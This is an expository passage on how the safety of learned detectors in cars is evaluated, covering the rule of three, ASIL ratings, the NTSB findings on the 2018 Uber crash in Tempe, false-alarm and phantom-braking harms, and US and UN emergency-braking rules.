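Let r be the probability of a death in any one mile, and assume that it is the same for every mile and that the miles are independent. The chance of driving n miles without a death is then

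(1 − r)ⁿ ≈ e^(−rn).

If r is high, a long clean record is unlikely. The 95% upper bound is the value of r at which the chance of a clean record, e^(−rn), is only 5%. Solving e^(−rn) = 0.05 gives rn = −ln 0.05, or about 3, so n miles without a death rule out only rates above about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three, and the same limit applied to the detectors that found all 348 pedestrians.

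In 2016 the research institute RAND used the 2013 US road death rate as a benchmark for self-driving cars. That year, 32,719 people died over nearly 3 trillion miles of driving, or about 1.09 per 100 million miles. Showing that a car is at least that safe requires 3/n to be no greater than 1.09 per 100 million, so n must be about 275 million miles. A hundred test cars averaging 25 mph day and night would need about 12.5 years to cover that distance. At the 2024 rate of 1.20 deaths per 100 million miles, the requirement is 250 million miles.

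Even a safe fleet would probably fail this test. Over 275 million miles, a fleet exactly as safe as human drivers would average three deaths and have none only 5% of the time. A fleet twice as safe would have none only 22% of the time. After one death, the distance needed rises to about 435 million miles.

Showing that a car is safer than human drivers can take even more miles. *Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) quotes RAND's estimate of 5 billion miles to show a 20% improvement and Volvo's estimate of 5 billion to show a 50% improvement. It criticises both estimates for relying on the bell curve, which is inaccurate when crashes are few. This criticism does not apply to the rule of three's figure of 275 million miles, because that rule does not use the bell curve.

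Test fleets have often driven far fewer miles than this when their developers have to make safety decisions. In March 2018 a test car belonging to Uber's Advanced Technologies Group killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. According to the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), Uber's cars had by then driven the route it was on about 50,000 times. The route was an 11.2-mile loop, so they had covered at most about 560,000 miles on it. By the rule of three, a record of no deaths over that distance would have been compatible with a death rate nearly 500 times that of human drivers.

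The record could also look reassuring because human operators were supervising the software. In the 18 months before the Tempe crash, Uber's test cars were involved in 37 crashes and incidents while driving themselves. Another vehicle hit the test car in 33 of these, and in none did a test car hit a pedestrian. But every car had at least one operator ready to take over, so the record reflected the performance of the software and the operators together and could not show what would happen when an operator looked away.

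Developers can measure injury rates sooner than death rates, because injuries are about 70 times as common. RAND's figure is 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles, so a car would need only about 3.9 million injury-free miles to show that its rate is no higher. Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues (2023), all at the robotaxi company Waymo, compared its cars with human drivers after 7.14 million miles with nobody at the wheel. They counted 0.41 crashes with a reported injury per million miles, or about three in all. Even if nobody had died, that distance would have ruled out only death rates above about 42 per 100 million miles. But injuries are an imperfect guide to deaths, because a detector that works well in slow traffic may still fail to recognise a pedestrian on a fast road at night.

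All these calculations assume that future miles will resemble past ones. If engineers retrain the detector or replace a sensor, the old miles are weaker evidence about the new version. Miles in the Arizona sun are also weak evidence about driving in snow, however many there are.

### Demonstrations and technology readiness levels

A demonstration offers much less evidence than a fleet's driving record, but it can be more persuasive. The people who stage it choose a road, weather and time of day that suit the system. Someone who watches a car drive itself smoothly for half an hour may conclude that the system is almost finished.

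Cummings argues that technology readiness levels can guard against this mistake. NASA proposed the scale in the 1970s to judge how close a new technology was to use in space, and it now has nine levels. At level 6, engineers have demonstrated a model or prototype in a relevant environment. At level 7, they have demonstrated it in the environment where it will operate, and at level 9 the finished system has worked successfully in service. The US government's audit office considers the risk of going ahead with a product acceptably low from level 7, when the technology has worked in its final form in a realistic environment.

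In 2021 Cummings placed self-driving cars at level 6, despite impressive demonstrations in Arizona and California. The cars were not in their final form, because lidar units were still changing, and engineers had to recalibrate and retrain the software that combines the sensors' data after each change. The cars also had not worked in a realistic environment, if that means the roads a mass-market car must drive on, because they could not cope reliably with rain, snow, low sun or faded lane markings.

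Cummings gives the Boeing 737 MAX as an example of a mistaken judgement. People treated it as a mature aircraft because the 737 had flown for more than 50 years, but its control software was new. She puts that software at about level 5 or 6 and argues that the aircraft as a whole was only as ready as its least mature part. By the same reasoning, a car with a new learned detector is only as ready as the detector, even if its brakes and steering have worked well for decades. Software is easier to overlook because NASA's descriptions of the levels never mention it.

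The evidence that skipping from level 6 to level 7 does harm is mainly financial. The audit office studied level 6 military technologies that programmes had treated as level 7, and found that 60% of the growth in costs came after production began. Cummings's verdict on self-driving cars is out of date. Waymo drove 7.14 million miles without a driver in Phoenix, San Francisco and Los Angeles as a service rather than a demonstration. But her distinction still applies, because a car can be at level 9 in Phoenix and level 6 in a city with snow, and a readiness level means little unless the environment is stated.

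### How counting on the driver lowers the safety requirement

Carmakers use ISO 26262, an international standard, to decide how much care to take over a part whose malfunction could hurt someone. Abbaspour, Mahadevan and colleagues (2026), in *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features*, describe how it works. The development team imagines a malfunction in a particular driving situation and rates it in three ways:

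- Severity runs from S0 (no injuries) to S3 (life-threatening injuries that the victim may not survive).
- Exposure, the probability of being in that situation, runs from E1 (very low) to E4 (high).
- Controllability runs from C0 (controllable in general) through C1 (simply controllable) and C2 (normally controllable) to C3 (difficult or impossible to control).

The three ratings together determine an Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL), from A for the lowest risk to D for the highest. A rating of QM (quality management) falls below A and means the standard requires no special safety measures. The table shows the results for S3, the most severe injuries.

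| Exposure | C1, simply controllable | C2, normally controllable | C3, difficult or impossible to control |
|---|---|---|---|
| E1, very low | QM | QM | A |
| E2, low | QM | A | B |
| E3, medium | A | B | C |
| E4, high | B | C | D |

When all three ratings are 1 or above, their sum determines the level in the table. A total of 10 gives D, 9 gives C, 8 gives B, 7 gives A and anything lower gives QM. A malfunction that could kill someone in a situation drivers encounter often scores 3 + 4 + 3 = 10, which is level D, if the team rates it as difficult to control. If the team decides that drivers can control it easily, the total falls to 8, which is level B. The malfunction could do the same harm in both cases, so the lower level depends entirely on what the team expects of the driver.

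The level determines how rigorously engineers must develop and check the part. The standard recommends software methods, such as inspections and types of test, more or less strongly depending on the level. Salay and Czarnecki counted 83 of these methods, and many don't suit a learned detector. By their estimate, engineers can't use about half of the verification and testing methods if a part has no specification, or about three quarters of the verification methods if nobody can interpret how it works. A high level is therefore hard for a learned detector to meet, which gives a team a practical reason to prefer a low one.

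Automation bias makes a rating of "simply controllable" doubtful. On the Gothenburg test track, more than a quarter of the supervising drivers hit an obstacle in plain view, which a driver without automation might have avoided easily. A team that bases its rating on such a driver overestimates how well someone will respond after months of relying on the system.

A better detector can also make each remaining failure harder to control, because drivers check it less. A team that expects drivers to catch a detector's errors may accept less rigorous development, even though drivers stop looking for errors when the detector seems reliable.

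Abbaspour and colleagues at the chipmaker Qualcomm show how this reasoning can remove a learned component from safety analysis entirely. They examined hands-off driving at Level 2, where a perception system has to recognise whether the car is on a motorway before offering to steer. In their example, the car is on a similar road nearby, which the system mistakes for the motorway. It offers to steer, and the driver accepts and takes her hands off the wheel. The car then leaves its lane and hits another vehicle.

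The team rated this S2 for severity, E2 for exposure and C2 for controllability. The total is 6, so the component is classed as QM, and the team notes that the driver is responsible for switching the function on only where it is safe. But the driver may not know which conditions the system needs, and the car has just indicated that the road is suitable. If the team rated the situation as difficult to control (C3), the result would be level A.

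According to Abbaspour and colleagues, developers often exclude QM components from rigorous safety evaluation because they assume these components cannot cause serious harm. The researchers would keep the QM rating but require a separate analysis under ISO 21448, a standard for hazards that arise without any malfunction. Their example shows that a QM rating can reflect confidence in the driver rather than the harmlessness of the component. It does not show how common the problem is, because they constructed the scenario themselves and assumed that its remaining risk was unacceptable.

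### The Tempe crash

Uber's test car in Tempe was a Volvo XC90 with lidar, radar, cameras and experimental driving software. At 9:58 p.m. on 18 March 2018, it was travelling at about 44 mph when Elaine Herzberg walked across the road ahead, pushing a bicycle, where there was no crosswalk. The sensors detected her 5.6 seconds before the car hit her, when it was about 350 feet away. The NTSB later reconstructed what the software did in those 5.6 seconds.

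| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Not moving |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Not moving |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches between vehicle and unknown object | Switches between not moving and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Not moving |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Not moving, partly in the car's lane |
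| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path |

Every time the software changed its classification of Herzberg, it discarded her earlier positions. Without them it could not calculate where she was going, so it predicted her path from what objects of that class usually do. It predicted that a vehicle or bicycle would continue along its lane and that an unknown object would stay where it was, so it did not predict that she would cross the road. The software never classified her as a pedestrian, and its designers had not programmed it to allow for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk.

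Uber's software made no allowance for people doing this, even though the company trained its operators to watch for it and operators told investigators that they routinely saw it.

1.5 seconds before impact, the software planned to steer around the pedestrian. By 1.2 seconds that was no longer possible, and it detected an emergency. It then suppressed braking for one second. Uber had included this pause because it worried that false alarms could make the car brake or swerve violently. During the pause the software was meant to check the hazard and look for another path, while the operator could take over. But the software didn't alert the operator when the pause began.

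After the pause, the software braked hard only if that could prevent the collision. Otherwise, it sounded an alarm and slowed the car gradually, even though harder braking would have reduced the force of the impact. In Tempe, the alarm came 0.2 seconds before the car hit Herzberg.

The pause delayed braking, and Uber's limits on deceleration slowed it further. Deceleration could not exceed 7 m/s² or increase faster than 5 m/s³. The brakes would therefore have taken 1.4 seconds to reach the maximum, but only 1.2 seconds remained. The software needed to recognise the danger earlier as well as act on it at once.

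The Volvo's own collision warning and AEB could have helped, but they switched off whenever Uber's software was driving. Fortune (2018), citing the NTSB's preliminary report, reported that this was to reduce "erratic behavior". The final report gives two technical reasons. The Volvo and Uber radars used the same frequencies and could have interfered with each other, and the brakes had no way to prioritize conflicting commands from the two systems.

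Volvo, which made the car, simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's movements with its own systems switched on. AEB avoided the collision in 17 of them and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed that the sensors worked perfectly. Thatcham Research, a British organisation that tests cars, also recreated the crash on a track, where the same model of Volvo either avoided a dummy or slowed down significantly before hitting it.

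Without the factory system, safety depended on the operator. She was streaming a television show on her phone and looked down towards it for 34% of the time the car was moving. She looked down again about six seconds before the impact, looked up about one second before it, and began to steer 0.02 seconds before the car struck Herzberg at 39 mph. The NTSB calculated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to notice Herzberg and respond.

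The NTSB named the operator's failure to watch the road as the probable cause, and described her long distraction as a typical effect of automation complacency. Streaming a show is more deliberate than the gradual loss of attention in most experiments, but she had already driven this route 73 times with the software in control. The NTSB also blamed Uber's poor risk assessment, weak supervision of operators and lack of measures against complacency. Other contributing factors were Herzberg's crossing outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs, and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing.

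Uber had evidence that its operators were not a dependable backup. Between April 2017 and February 2018, it caught 18 of them breaking its phone policy, although supervisors rarely reviewed the video from the in-car cameras. In autumn 2017 it reduced the crew from two people to one, because a new tablet made events easier to record and the change let the company run more cars. Uber had practical reasons for pausing the brakes, disabling the factory system and removing the second person, but together these decisions left one operator as the only protection when the software failed.

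### What Uber changed

Uber stopped testing on public roads after the crash and resumed in December 2018 with a redesigned system. It changed the frequency of its radars and worked with Volvo to set priorities between the two braking systems, so that Volvo's collision warning and AEB could stay on. Uber's own software no longer paused before braking, and it braked hard even when it could only reduce the severity of a crash. Uber also raised the limit on how quickly braking could build up from 5 to 20 m/s³, which cut the time to reach 7 m/s² from 1.4 seconds to 0.35.

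The software also kept an object's earlier positions when its classification changed, and it allowed for pedestrians crossing anywhere. Two people rode in each car again. A camera monitored the person in the driver's seat, and if she looked away for several seconds, the system sounded a chime and sent a report to her supervisor.

In a simulation of the Tempe crash, Uber found that its new software would have recognised Herzberg as a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original impact and braked in time. This is weak evidence of how the software would handle other unusual scenes, because engineers had redesigned it with this crash in mind. Uber also reported that removing the pause had not led to more false alarms. But it was now testing at no more than 25 mph on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh, while the car in Tempe was allowed to go 45 mph. At the lower speed the software has more time to check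 a hazard before it must brake hard, so the result does not show that Uber could have removed the pause safely in Tempe.

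## When a false alarm is harmless

Uber's engineers made their software wait a second before braking because they feared false alarms, and in Tempe it waited that second during a real emergency. The fear was reasonable, because a car that brakes hard for nothing can cause a crash. But a car can respond to a false detection in many other ways without hurting anybody. A component's failure is harmless if it leaves the risk no higher than it would be in the same car without that component.

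### From a stored clip to a turn of the wheel

Each row of the table assumes that the detector has reported a hazard that is not there.

| Role | What the false alarm does | Who could suffer, and how |
|---|---|---|
| Record an event | The car stores a needless clip | Nobody on the road |
| Adjust the headlights | The beam dips for a car that isn't there | A pedestrian whom the driver now sees too late |
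| Tighten a reversible seat belt | A motor tugs the belt, then lets go | The occupant, who gets a fright |
| Prepare the brakes | Pressure builds, but the car does not slow | The driver behind, if the next touch of the pedal brakes too hard |
| Show an icon | The driver glances at the display | Anyone ahead during the glance |
| Sound a chime | The driver may brake or swerve in surprise | The driver behind, or people in the next lane |
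| Give a brief brake pulse | The car loses a few km/h | A driver following very closely |
| Brake fully | The car may stop in its lane | People in the car behind, and in the braking car if it is hit |
| Steer | The car leaves its path | People in the next lane, oncoming traffic, cyclists |

A false alarm is almost always harmless when the detector only triggers a recording. A needless clip takes up memory and matters only if it overwrites one that somebody needs later. Stored events can also help settle disputes about other functions. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US agency that writes car safety rules and investigates defects, has investigated unwanted braking in Hondas. It asked the company which stored braking event was closest to each reported incident, according to American Honda's reply.

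If automatic headlights dip the main beam for an oncoming car that is not there, the driver is left with a darker road than she might have had if she had controlled the lights herself. Shining extra light on a suspected pedestrian avoids this problem, provided the light does not dazzle anyone.

A reversible seat belt uses a small motor to tighten the belt when a crash seems likely and loosens it if no crash follows. Many cars also have an explosive device that tightens the belt but works only once. If a false alarm set it off, the occupant would have less protection in the next crash. A designer can therefore let a detector of doubtful reliability trigger the motor, but should not let it trigger the explosive device.

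Preparing the brakes is harmless as long as the pedal works as the driver expects. But some designs also make the brakes respond more strongly to a light touch, so a driver who meant to slow gently may stop abruptly in front of a following car.

An icon draws only a glance, but a car at 100 km/h travels about 28 metres during a one-second glance. A chime is more distracting and can make a driver brake before she has looked, which endangers the driver behind just as if the car had braked by itself.

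Unlike the others, a false steering action can put the car in the path of people who were in no danger. When a commenter on NHTSA's emergency braking rule preferred steering around the car ahead to braking behind it, the agency replied that darting into an adjacent lane could cause a different type of crash (*Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles*, 2024). NHTSA was discussing a swerve around a real obstacle. A swerve after a false alarm would carry that risk without any benefit.

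### The driver behind

How much false braking endangers the car behind depends mainly on how much speed the front car loses. Suppose the driver behind brakes exactly as the front car does, but later, because she needs time to react. Both cars end up at the same lower speed. She has held her old speed for longer, so the gap between them shrinks by

gap lost = speed lost × reaction time.

The table applies this to two cars travelling at 80 km/h, with a reaction time of 1.5 seconds.

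| False action by the front car | Speed lost | Gap lost |
|---|---|---|
| A pulse of 3 m/s² for 0.3 seconds | 3 km/h | 1.4 m |
| Hard braking at 7 m/s² for 1 second | 25 km/h | 10.5 m |
| Hard braking at 7 m/s² to a standstill | 80 km/h | 33 m |

A driver following one second behind has a gap of 22 metres. She avoids a collision in the first two cases and hits the front car in the third. If both cars can brake equally hard and the front car stops completely, she needs a time gap at least as long as her reaction time to avoid hitting it.

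Many drivers leave less room than that. Mobileye, which supplies driver aids to carmakers, cited research to NHTSA that found a median time gap of 1.74 seconds at ten sites. This is about 39 metres at 80 km/h, so a driver at the median would stop with about 5 metres to spare. Half of drivers follow more closely, and some will be looking elsewhere when the brake lights come on. If the following driver takes 2.5 seconds to react, even the one-second burst of braking shortens the gap by 17.5 metres.

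The harm from a false stop depends on the traffic behind, which a forward-facing detector does not observe. On an empty road, the stop may only frighten the people in the car. A brief pulse of braking is close to harmless for nearly everyone, but full braking is harmless only when nobody is close behind and the car moves off again before anyone arrives. Limiting how hard or how long the car brakes reduces the speed lost in a false alarm, but it also weakens the response to a real hazard.

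### Why most triggers can be false

A false alarm can also do harm by adding to a long run of others. Call it a trigger whenever the car acts on a detection. Suppose that a driver meets one real emergency per 100,000 km, that the detector catches 95% of them, and that it also produces one false trigger per 10,000 km. Over 100,000 km, the car responds to 0.95 real emergencies on average and to 10 false ones. The share of triggers that are real is

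0.95 / (0.95 + 10) ≈ 9%.

The detector misses only 1 emergency in 20, but about 10 out of 11 triggers are false because emergencies are rare. The next table keeps the same detection rate and changes only the number of false triggers.

| One false trigger per | False triggers in 100,000 km | Real triggers in 100,000 km | Share that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 km | 100 | 0.95 | 1% |
| 10,000 km | 10 | 0.95 | 9% |
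| 105,000 km | 0.95 | 0.95 | 50% |
| 1,000,000 km | 0.1 | 0.95 | 90% |

For half the triggers to be real, engineers must cut false ones to about one per 105,000 km, less than a tenth of the original rate. Detecting every emergency would raise the share of real triggers only from 8.7% to 9.1%. A careful driver who gets into half as many emergencies would have even less reason to believe the aid, because fewer than 5% of its triggers would be real.

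These rates are invented to illustrate how the same detector can suit one role and not another. Someone who drives 15,000 km a year would have three false triggers every two years and a real emergency about once in seven years. If each trigger only tugs the seat belt, few people would object. If each one brakes the car hard, and one false braking in a thousand leads to a rear-end collision, the false triggers add one crash per 10 million km. The brakes might still prevent far more crashes than that, but their false triggers would cause some.

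### What drivers learn from needless alarms

A driver who hears ten false alarms for every correct one has good reason to doubt the next. She may wait to see the hazard for herself before braking, or she may turn the aid off. The false alarms can then cause harm months later, when she fails to react in time to a real hazard.

A driver who ignores a warning is no worse off than one whose car has no warning, unless she has come to follow other cars more closely because she counts on the aid. Her risk can also rise when several aids share one chime or one off switch. If a poor detector and a good one use the same sound, she learns from the poor detector's false alarms to ignore both, and she would be safer if the carmaker had left the poor one out.

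Collision warning systems give many unnecessary alarms even when the object they detect is real. *Unnecessary Alarms in Driving* (Kaß, 2019) cites field data in which about half of forward collision alarms were unnecessary. The systems had followed their rules correctly, but drivers responded to these alarms little or not at all.

Kaß ran four driving simulator studies to find out why. The usual warning system calculates a time to collision from physical measurements. A driver also knows what she is about to do and guesses what others intend. For example, if the car ahead is slowing to turn off the road, she may expect it to be gone before she reaches it. The system still predicts a collision and warns her. Preventing this kind of alarm requires better prediction of what people will do. A more accurate detector would not prevent it, because the detector has already found a real car in the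 right place.

Drivers in the studies accepted unnecessary alarms less than useful ones, but they did not think less of the whole system. They responded moderately to the unnecessary alarms at first, and less strongly as the alarms were repeated. Kaß judged the effects on responses and acceptance "rather uncritical" overall.

That verdict casts doubt on the idea that a few false alarms ruin a warning system. A weaker response to a needless alarm can even be an improvement, because the driver brakes less for nothing, but it may carry over to alarms that matter. Simulator sessions are also much shorter than the years an owner spends with a car, and a participant has less reason to turn the warning off than someone who hears the chime on every commute. Kaß did the work as a doctoral student at the carmaker Opel, which had an interest in warnings that customers accept.

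With automatic emergency braking, false alarms may affect drivers differently, because the car acts whether or not they believe the alarm. In *Is Too Much System Caution Counterproductive?*, Fu and colleagues (2020) had 48 people drive through a simulated suburb in cars with this feature. The system either missed hazards, worked perfectly or braked in response to false alarms. The cars were described as Level 3, but the drivers had to monitor the system for failures, which is closer to SAE's definition of Level 2.

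Drivers were more vigilant when automatic braking was less sensitive, and they performed better when a potentially fatal failure occurred. Meyer's distinction between reliance and compliance may explain this. A driver who has watched her car fail to brake for a hazard learns that she cannot rely on it. A driver whose car brakes for anything that might be a hazard may conclude that it will never miss one, even if the false alarms annoy her. False braking would then make her less attentive, as well as endangering the car behind.

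The experiment does not show that carmakers should make AEB miss more hazards. The system doesn't brake for hazards it misses, so drivers' better vigilance has to make up for that before anybody is safer. The study measured drivers' behaviour in one simulated setting, not total crashes on the road. Participants experienced misses within a single session, whereas an owner might drive for years before the first one, or never notice it because she braked in time herself. The sample was also small, with 48 people divided among three kinds of braking. Fu and colleagues also found that drivers did significantly worse with higher levels of automation whichever way the braking erred, so changing the threshold does not remove the problem of supervision.

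### Investigations of unwanted braking

When a car brakes for an obstacle that isn't there, owners call it phantom braking. NHTSA investigates suspected defects in two stages, first a preliminary evaluation to gauge the scope of the problem, then an engineering analysis to examine how often it happens and what harm it does. The second stage can lead to a recall, but starting it doesn't mean NHTSA has found the cars defective.

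In February 2022 the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration opened a preliminary evaluation of about 416,000 Tesla Model 3 and Model Y cars after 354 complaints of unexpected braking. It knew of no crashes or injuries at the time.

NHTSA began investigating Honda's CR-V and Accord the same month. S&P Global AutoTechInsight's *NHTSA investigates 1.7 million Honda vehicles over reports of inadvertent AEB* reports that the investigation covered 1,732,000 vehicles and that six complaints alleged a collision with minor injuries. NHTSA later moved the case to an engineering analysis and added model years, which brought the total to 3 million vehicles, according to Carscoops. Value the Markets' *US probe of Hondas that can activate emergency braking for no reason* reports that owners complained that dealers could not reproduce the inadvertent braking and told them it was normal.

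NHTSA opened a separate investigation into inadvertent automatic braking in the Honda Insight and Passport in March 2024. It covered 250,712 vehicles and began with 46 complaints, three crashes or fires and two injuries (Claims Journal, 2024). On 17 January 2025 the agency began an engineering analysis and raised its estimate to 295,125 vehicles (NHTSA, *Inadvertent Automatic Emergency Braking*, 2025). By then it had 475 reports, including 106 consumer complaints (TFLcar, *NHTSA Intensifies Investigation Into Honda Insight, Passport Over Automatic Braking System Problem*). Three reports mentioned a crash, two of those alleged an injury, and nobody had died. Honda suggested that some customers might not have understood the system and its limits, according to *Forward Collision Avoidance*, a copy of the agency's summary.

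Honda's explanation may be right in some cases. A driver who plans to change lanes can be surprised when her car brakes for a slower vehicle ahead, even though the software worked as intended. But she did not need the braking, so it still counts as a false alarm, and it endangers the driver behind as much as braking for a shadow would.

These counts are a poor measure of how often unwanted braking happens. The 475 reports work out to about one per 620 vehicles. But if each of the 295,125 cars drove 15,000 km a year and braked falsely once per 105,000 km, the fleet would have about 42,000 false brakings a year. Either the true rate is far lower or most owners never report false braking. The share of reports that mention a crash, three in 475, is also a poor estimate of the danger, because someone who has crashed is more likely to file a report than someone who was only startled. The reports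 do show that owners connect some crashes with unwanted braking, which is reason enough not to assume that false braking is harmless.

False braking can be more dangerous in a heavy lorry. NHTSA began investigating certain Freightliner trucks in May 2023 after 18 complaints. In some of the reported incidents, the truck stopped completely in its lane. The investigation was still active in late November 2026, according to Land Line's *NHTSA: Automatic emergency braking ‘has not progressed’ as expected*. Truckers had told regulators that the shadow of an overpass, or a guardrail on a curve, could set off the brakes.

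### False-activation tests in the US and UN rules

Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standard 127 (FMVSS 127), the US automatic emergency braking (AEB) rule for cars and light trucks, includes two track tests for false braking, which the US Department of Transportation called the steel trench plate and pass-through scenarios in its 2023 proposal. In the first, the car drives at 80 km/h over a steel plate like those used to cover holes in the road. The plate reflects radar strongly and can resemble a stopped vehicle. In the second, the car drives at the same speed between two stationary vehicles in the lanes on either side. The car fails if AEB adds 0.25 g or more of deceleration (about 2.5 m/s²) to whatever braking the driver is doing, so a car that brakes lightly for no reason can still pass.

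Both tests cover known causes of false braking. A car that fails them clearly has a problem, but passing is much weaker evidence that a car rarely brakes falsely. By the rule of three, it takes about 316,000 km of varied driving without any false braking to show with 95% confidence that a car brakes falsely no more than once per 105,000 km. Two scenes on a test track cannot replace that distance, and they include neither shadows nor a car ahead that is about to turn off.

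The rest of FMVSS 127 pushes designers towards earlier braking. It requires a car to avoid hitting a vehicle ahead at speeds up to 62 mph (100 km/h), according to National Law Review's *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127*. UN Regulation 152, which many other countries use, requires full avoidance only up to a relative speed of 40 km/h, as NHTSA noted in 2024. A car that brakes at 7 m/s² must start about 9 metres from a stationary vehicle at 40 km/h, when the time to collision is 0.8 seconds, and about 55 metres away at 100 km/h, when it is 2 seconds. Almost any driver who meant to steer away would have done so by the time 0.8 seconds remained, but with 2 seconds left she might still be about to change lanes.

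Volkswagen, Porsche and Rivian made a similar argument to the agency about cars that follow each other closely. In one of the rule's tests, the gap can be as short as 12 metres at 80 km/h when the car in front brakes. Manufacturers said the system would have to predict a collision from further away and earlier, when its estimate is less accurate, and that this could cause phantom braking. They also said immediate braking at full force would be an uncontrollable hazard for the traffic behind.

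NHTSA answered that the requirement was achievable. In trials with a 12-metre gap and the hardest braking by the car in front, one of six cars from the 2023 model year had passed all five runs and another had passed two. The agency said that phantom braking is a defect when it creates an unreasonable safety risk, and that manufacturers must prevent or fix it. The trials support the agency's claim that a car can brake in time, but they don't show how often the same cars would brake for nothing on ordinary roads. Treating false braking as a defect also means that much of it is found only after the cars have gone on sale, through investigations that depend on owners' complaints.

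Under UN Regulation 152, a manufacturer must show the approval authority that its system is designed to avoid emergency braking when no collision is imminent. This can cover more situations than two fixed tests, but it depends more on the quality of the manufacturer's evidence and how closely the authority examines it. The regulation's lower speed requirement also lets designers wait longer before braking on fast roads, though this prevents fewer collisions there.

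The US rule has been in dispute since NHTSA issued it in May 2024. That November, the agency clarified the warning signals and corrected an error in a pedestrian test but denied the manufacturers' other requests, according to the Federal Register's *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles* (2024). The Alliance for Automotive Innovation, which represents most large carmakers, challenged the rule in court in January 2025, and the court put the case on hold the next month while the government reviewed the rule.

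On 24 November 2026 NHTSA proposed to move the deadline for major manufacturers to meet its automatic emergency braking rule from 1 September 2029 to 1 September 2031. *Trump’s Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years* cites preliminary tests in which 2025 model-year cars struggled to avoid contact consistently at high speed and in low light. The agency also asked for data on false braking and the danger of unexpected braking, and it could change the rule itself in response.

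The Alliance welcomed the move. Its head, John Bozzella, said that without substantial changes the standard would make cars drive unpredictably and erratically (Boursorama, *Les États-Unis proposent d'accorder aux constructeurs automobiles jusqu'en 2031*). Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety, a campaign group, called the extension an unnecessary delay that puts road users at further risk (quoted in Perez, 2026, *Feds Want to Delay Critical Automatic Emergency Braking Tech in New Cars*). Poor performance at speed and in the dark is mainly a problem of missed hazards, so those tests do not show whether the standard would cause more phantom braking. The extension was still a proposal when CollisionWeek's *NHTSA Proposes Two-Year Extension of Automatic Emergency Braking Deadline* (2026) described it on 1 December, and the 2029 deadline stands unless NHTSA adopts the change.

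## The argument for confining learned detectors to roles where failure does no harm

A false alarm that only triggers a recording hurts nobody, but one that stops the car on a motorway can injure the people behind it. A cautious designer might therefore let a learned detector store clips or light up the road, and never let it brake or steer. The argument for that restriction has four premises:

1. Nobody can show in advance that a detector's errors in rare scenes are rare enough.
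2. In some roles, those errors leave the risk no higher than it would be without the detector.
3. Drivers who have the detector watch the road as carefully as they would without it.
4. Giving up the stronger roles costs less than the harm this avoids.

If all four are true, a learned detector should hold only the roles in which its failure is harmless.

The cases in the previous section support premise 2 for false alarms, but for misses, premise 2 depends on premise 3. When a detector misses a pedestrian, the driver is no worse off than she would be without the detector, provided she is still looking. If she has stopped looking because she has the detector, even one that only shows an icon on the dashboard can leave her worse off. So if premise 3 is false, fewer roles are harmless, and the argument rules out more functions than it first seems to.

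Not everyone who favours the restriction needs premise 4, which compares drawbacks. Someone who believes that a carmaker must never add a part that can make a person less safe would accept the conclusion whatever its drawbacks, but a person who wants as few crashes as possible would accept it only if premise 4 is true.

### What testing cannot settle

The National Academies committee provides the strongest support for premise 1. It found that learned components have significant error rates, partly because sensors never capture the whole scene and partly because the components work statistically. The people who label training images also introduce errors when they omit a bounding box or misplace it.

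The committee explains why adding a novelty detector, which raises an alarm when a scene is unlike anything in the training data, cannot close the gap. Engineers need novel scenes to train it, but once they have collected such a scene, they will usually want to train the main detector on it too, and then it is no longer novel. They can hold back some unusual objects and measure what share of them the novelty detector flags. That rate applies to future driving only if those objects are representative of the strange things the car will encounter, and nobody can check this before the car is in use.

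Neural networks also tend to learn only the features that their training task requires. A network that has learned to tell cars from lorries by size may ignore all their other features, so it would not detect that a vehicle of ordinary size was strange in some other way.

More driving eventually fixes the shortage of test miles behind the rule of three, but adding test images does not fix this problem if they still show only the kinds of oddity that somebody thought to include.

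The committee called for engineers to redesign learned detectors so that they keep a verified level of accuracy in all their operating conditions, with stricter targets for scenes where an error would do more harm. It also wants cars to act cautiously when a detection is uncertain, for example by slowing down until an object ahead becomes recognisable. How accurate a detector must be then depends partly on how well the rest of the car can compensate for its errors. The committee did not conclude that learned detectors should be kept from controlling the brakes, and a designer can accept premise 1 and still let a detector brake if something else limits the damage.

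### Cummings's case for human oversight

Cummings came closer to the restriction in 2021, when she wrote that systems using AI "should not be operating in safety critical systems without significant human oversight". She argued that learned components have only bottom-up reasoning, which builds a picture of the world from what the senses deliver, while people also use top-down reasoning, which fills in what is missing from experience and expectation. A driver who sees lane markings half covered by snow can infer where the line runs, but a detector that learned from clear markings may find no line.

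She ranks driving tasks by how much uncertainty they involve. Staying between two clear lines is a skill, and machines do it well. Stopping at a stop sign means choosing the right rule. Recognising the sign when leaves cover half of it takes knowledge, and making sense of several contradictory signs takes expert judgement. In Las Vegas in 2017, a lorry backed slowly towards a driverless shuttle. The lorry's driver expected it to make room, as a human driver would have, but the shuttle had no rule for this and could not reverse, and the lorry hit it.

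Cummings did not want to ban learned components. She gave examples of machines that assist people, such as a robotic arm that takes over a pilot's routine tasks and software that sorts scans for radiologists. She also warned that demanding perfection could mean losing real benefits, and thought slow shuttles in protected places might be worth having despite their flaws.

Her proposal is weakest in its reliance on a human overseer. She wrote that Tesla drivers had died using Autopilot because they did not realise that the car still needed their judgement. If drivers tend to stop checking a machine that usually works, human oversight protects people least when the machine has been performing well. Her remedy depends on premise 3 as much as the four-premise argument does.

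### The crash record of driverless cars

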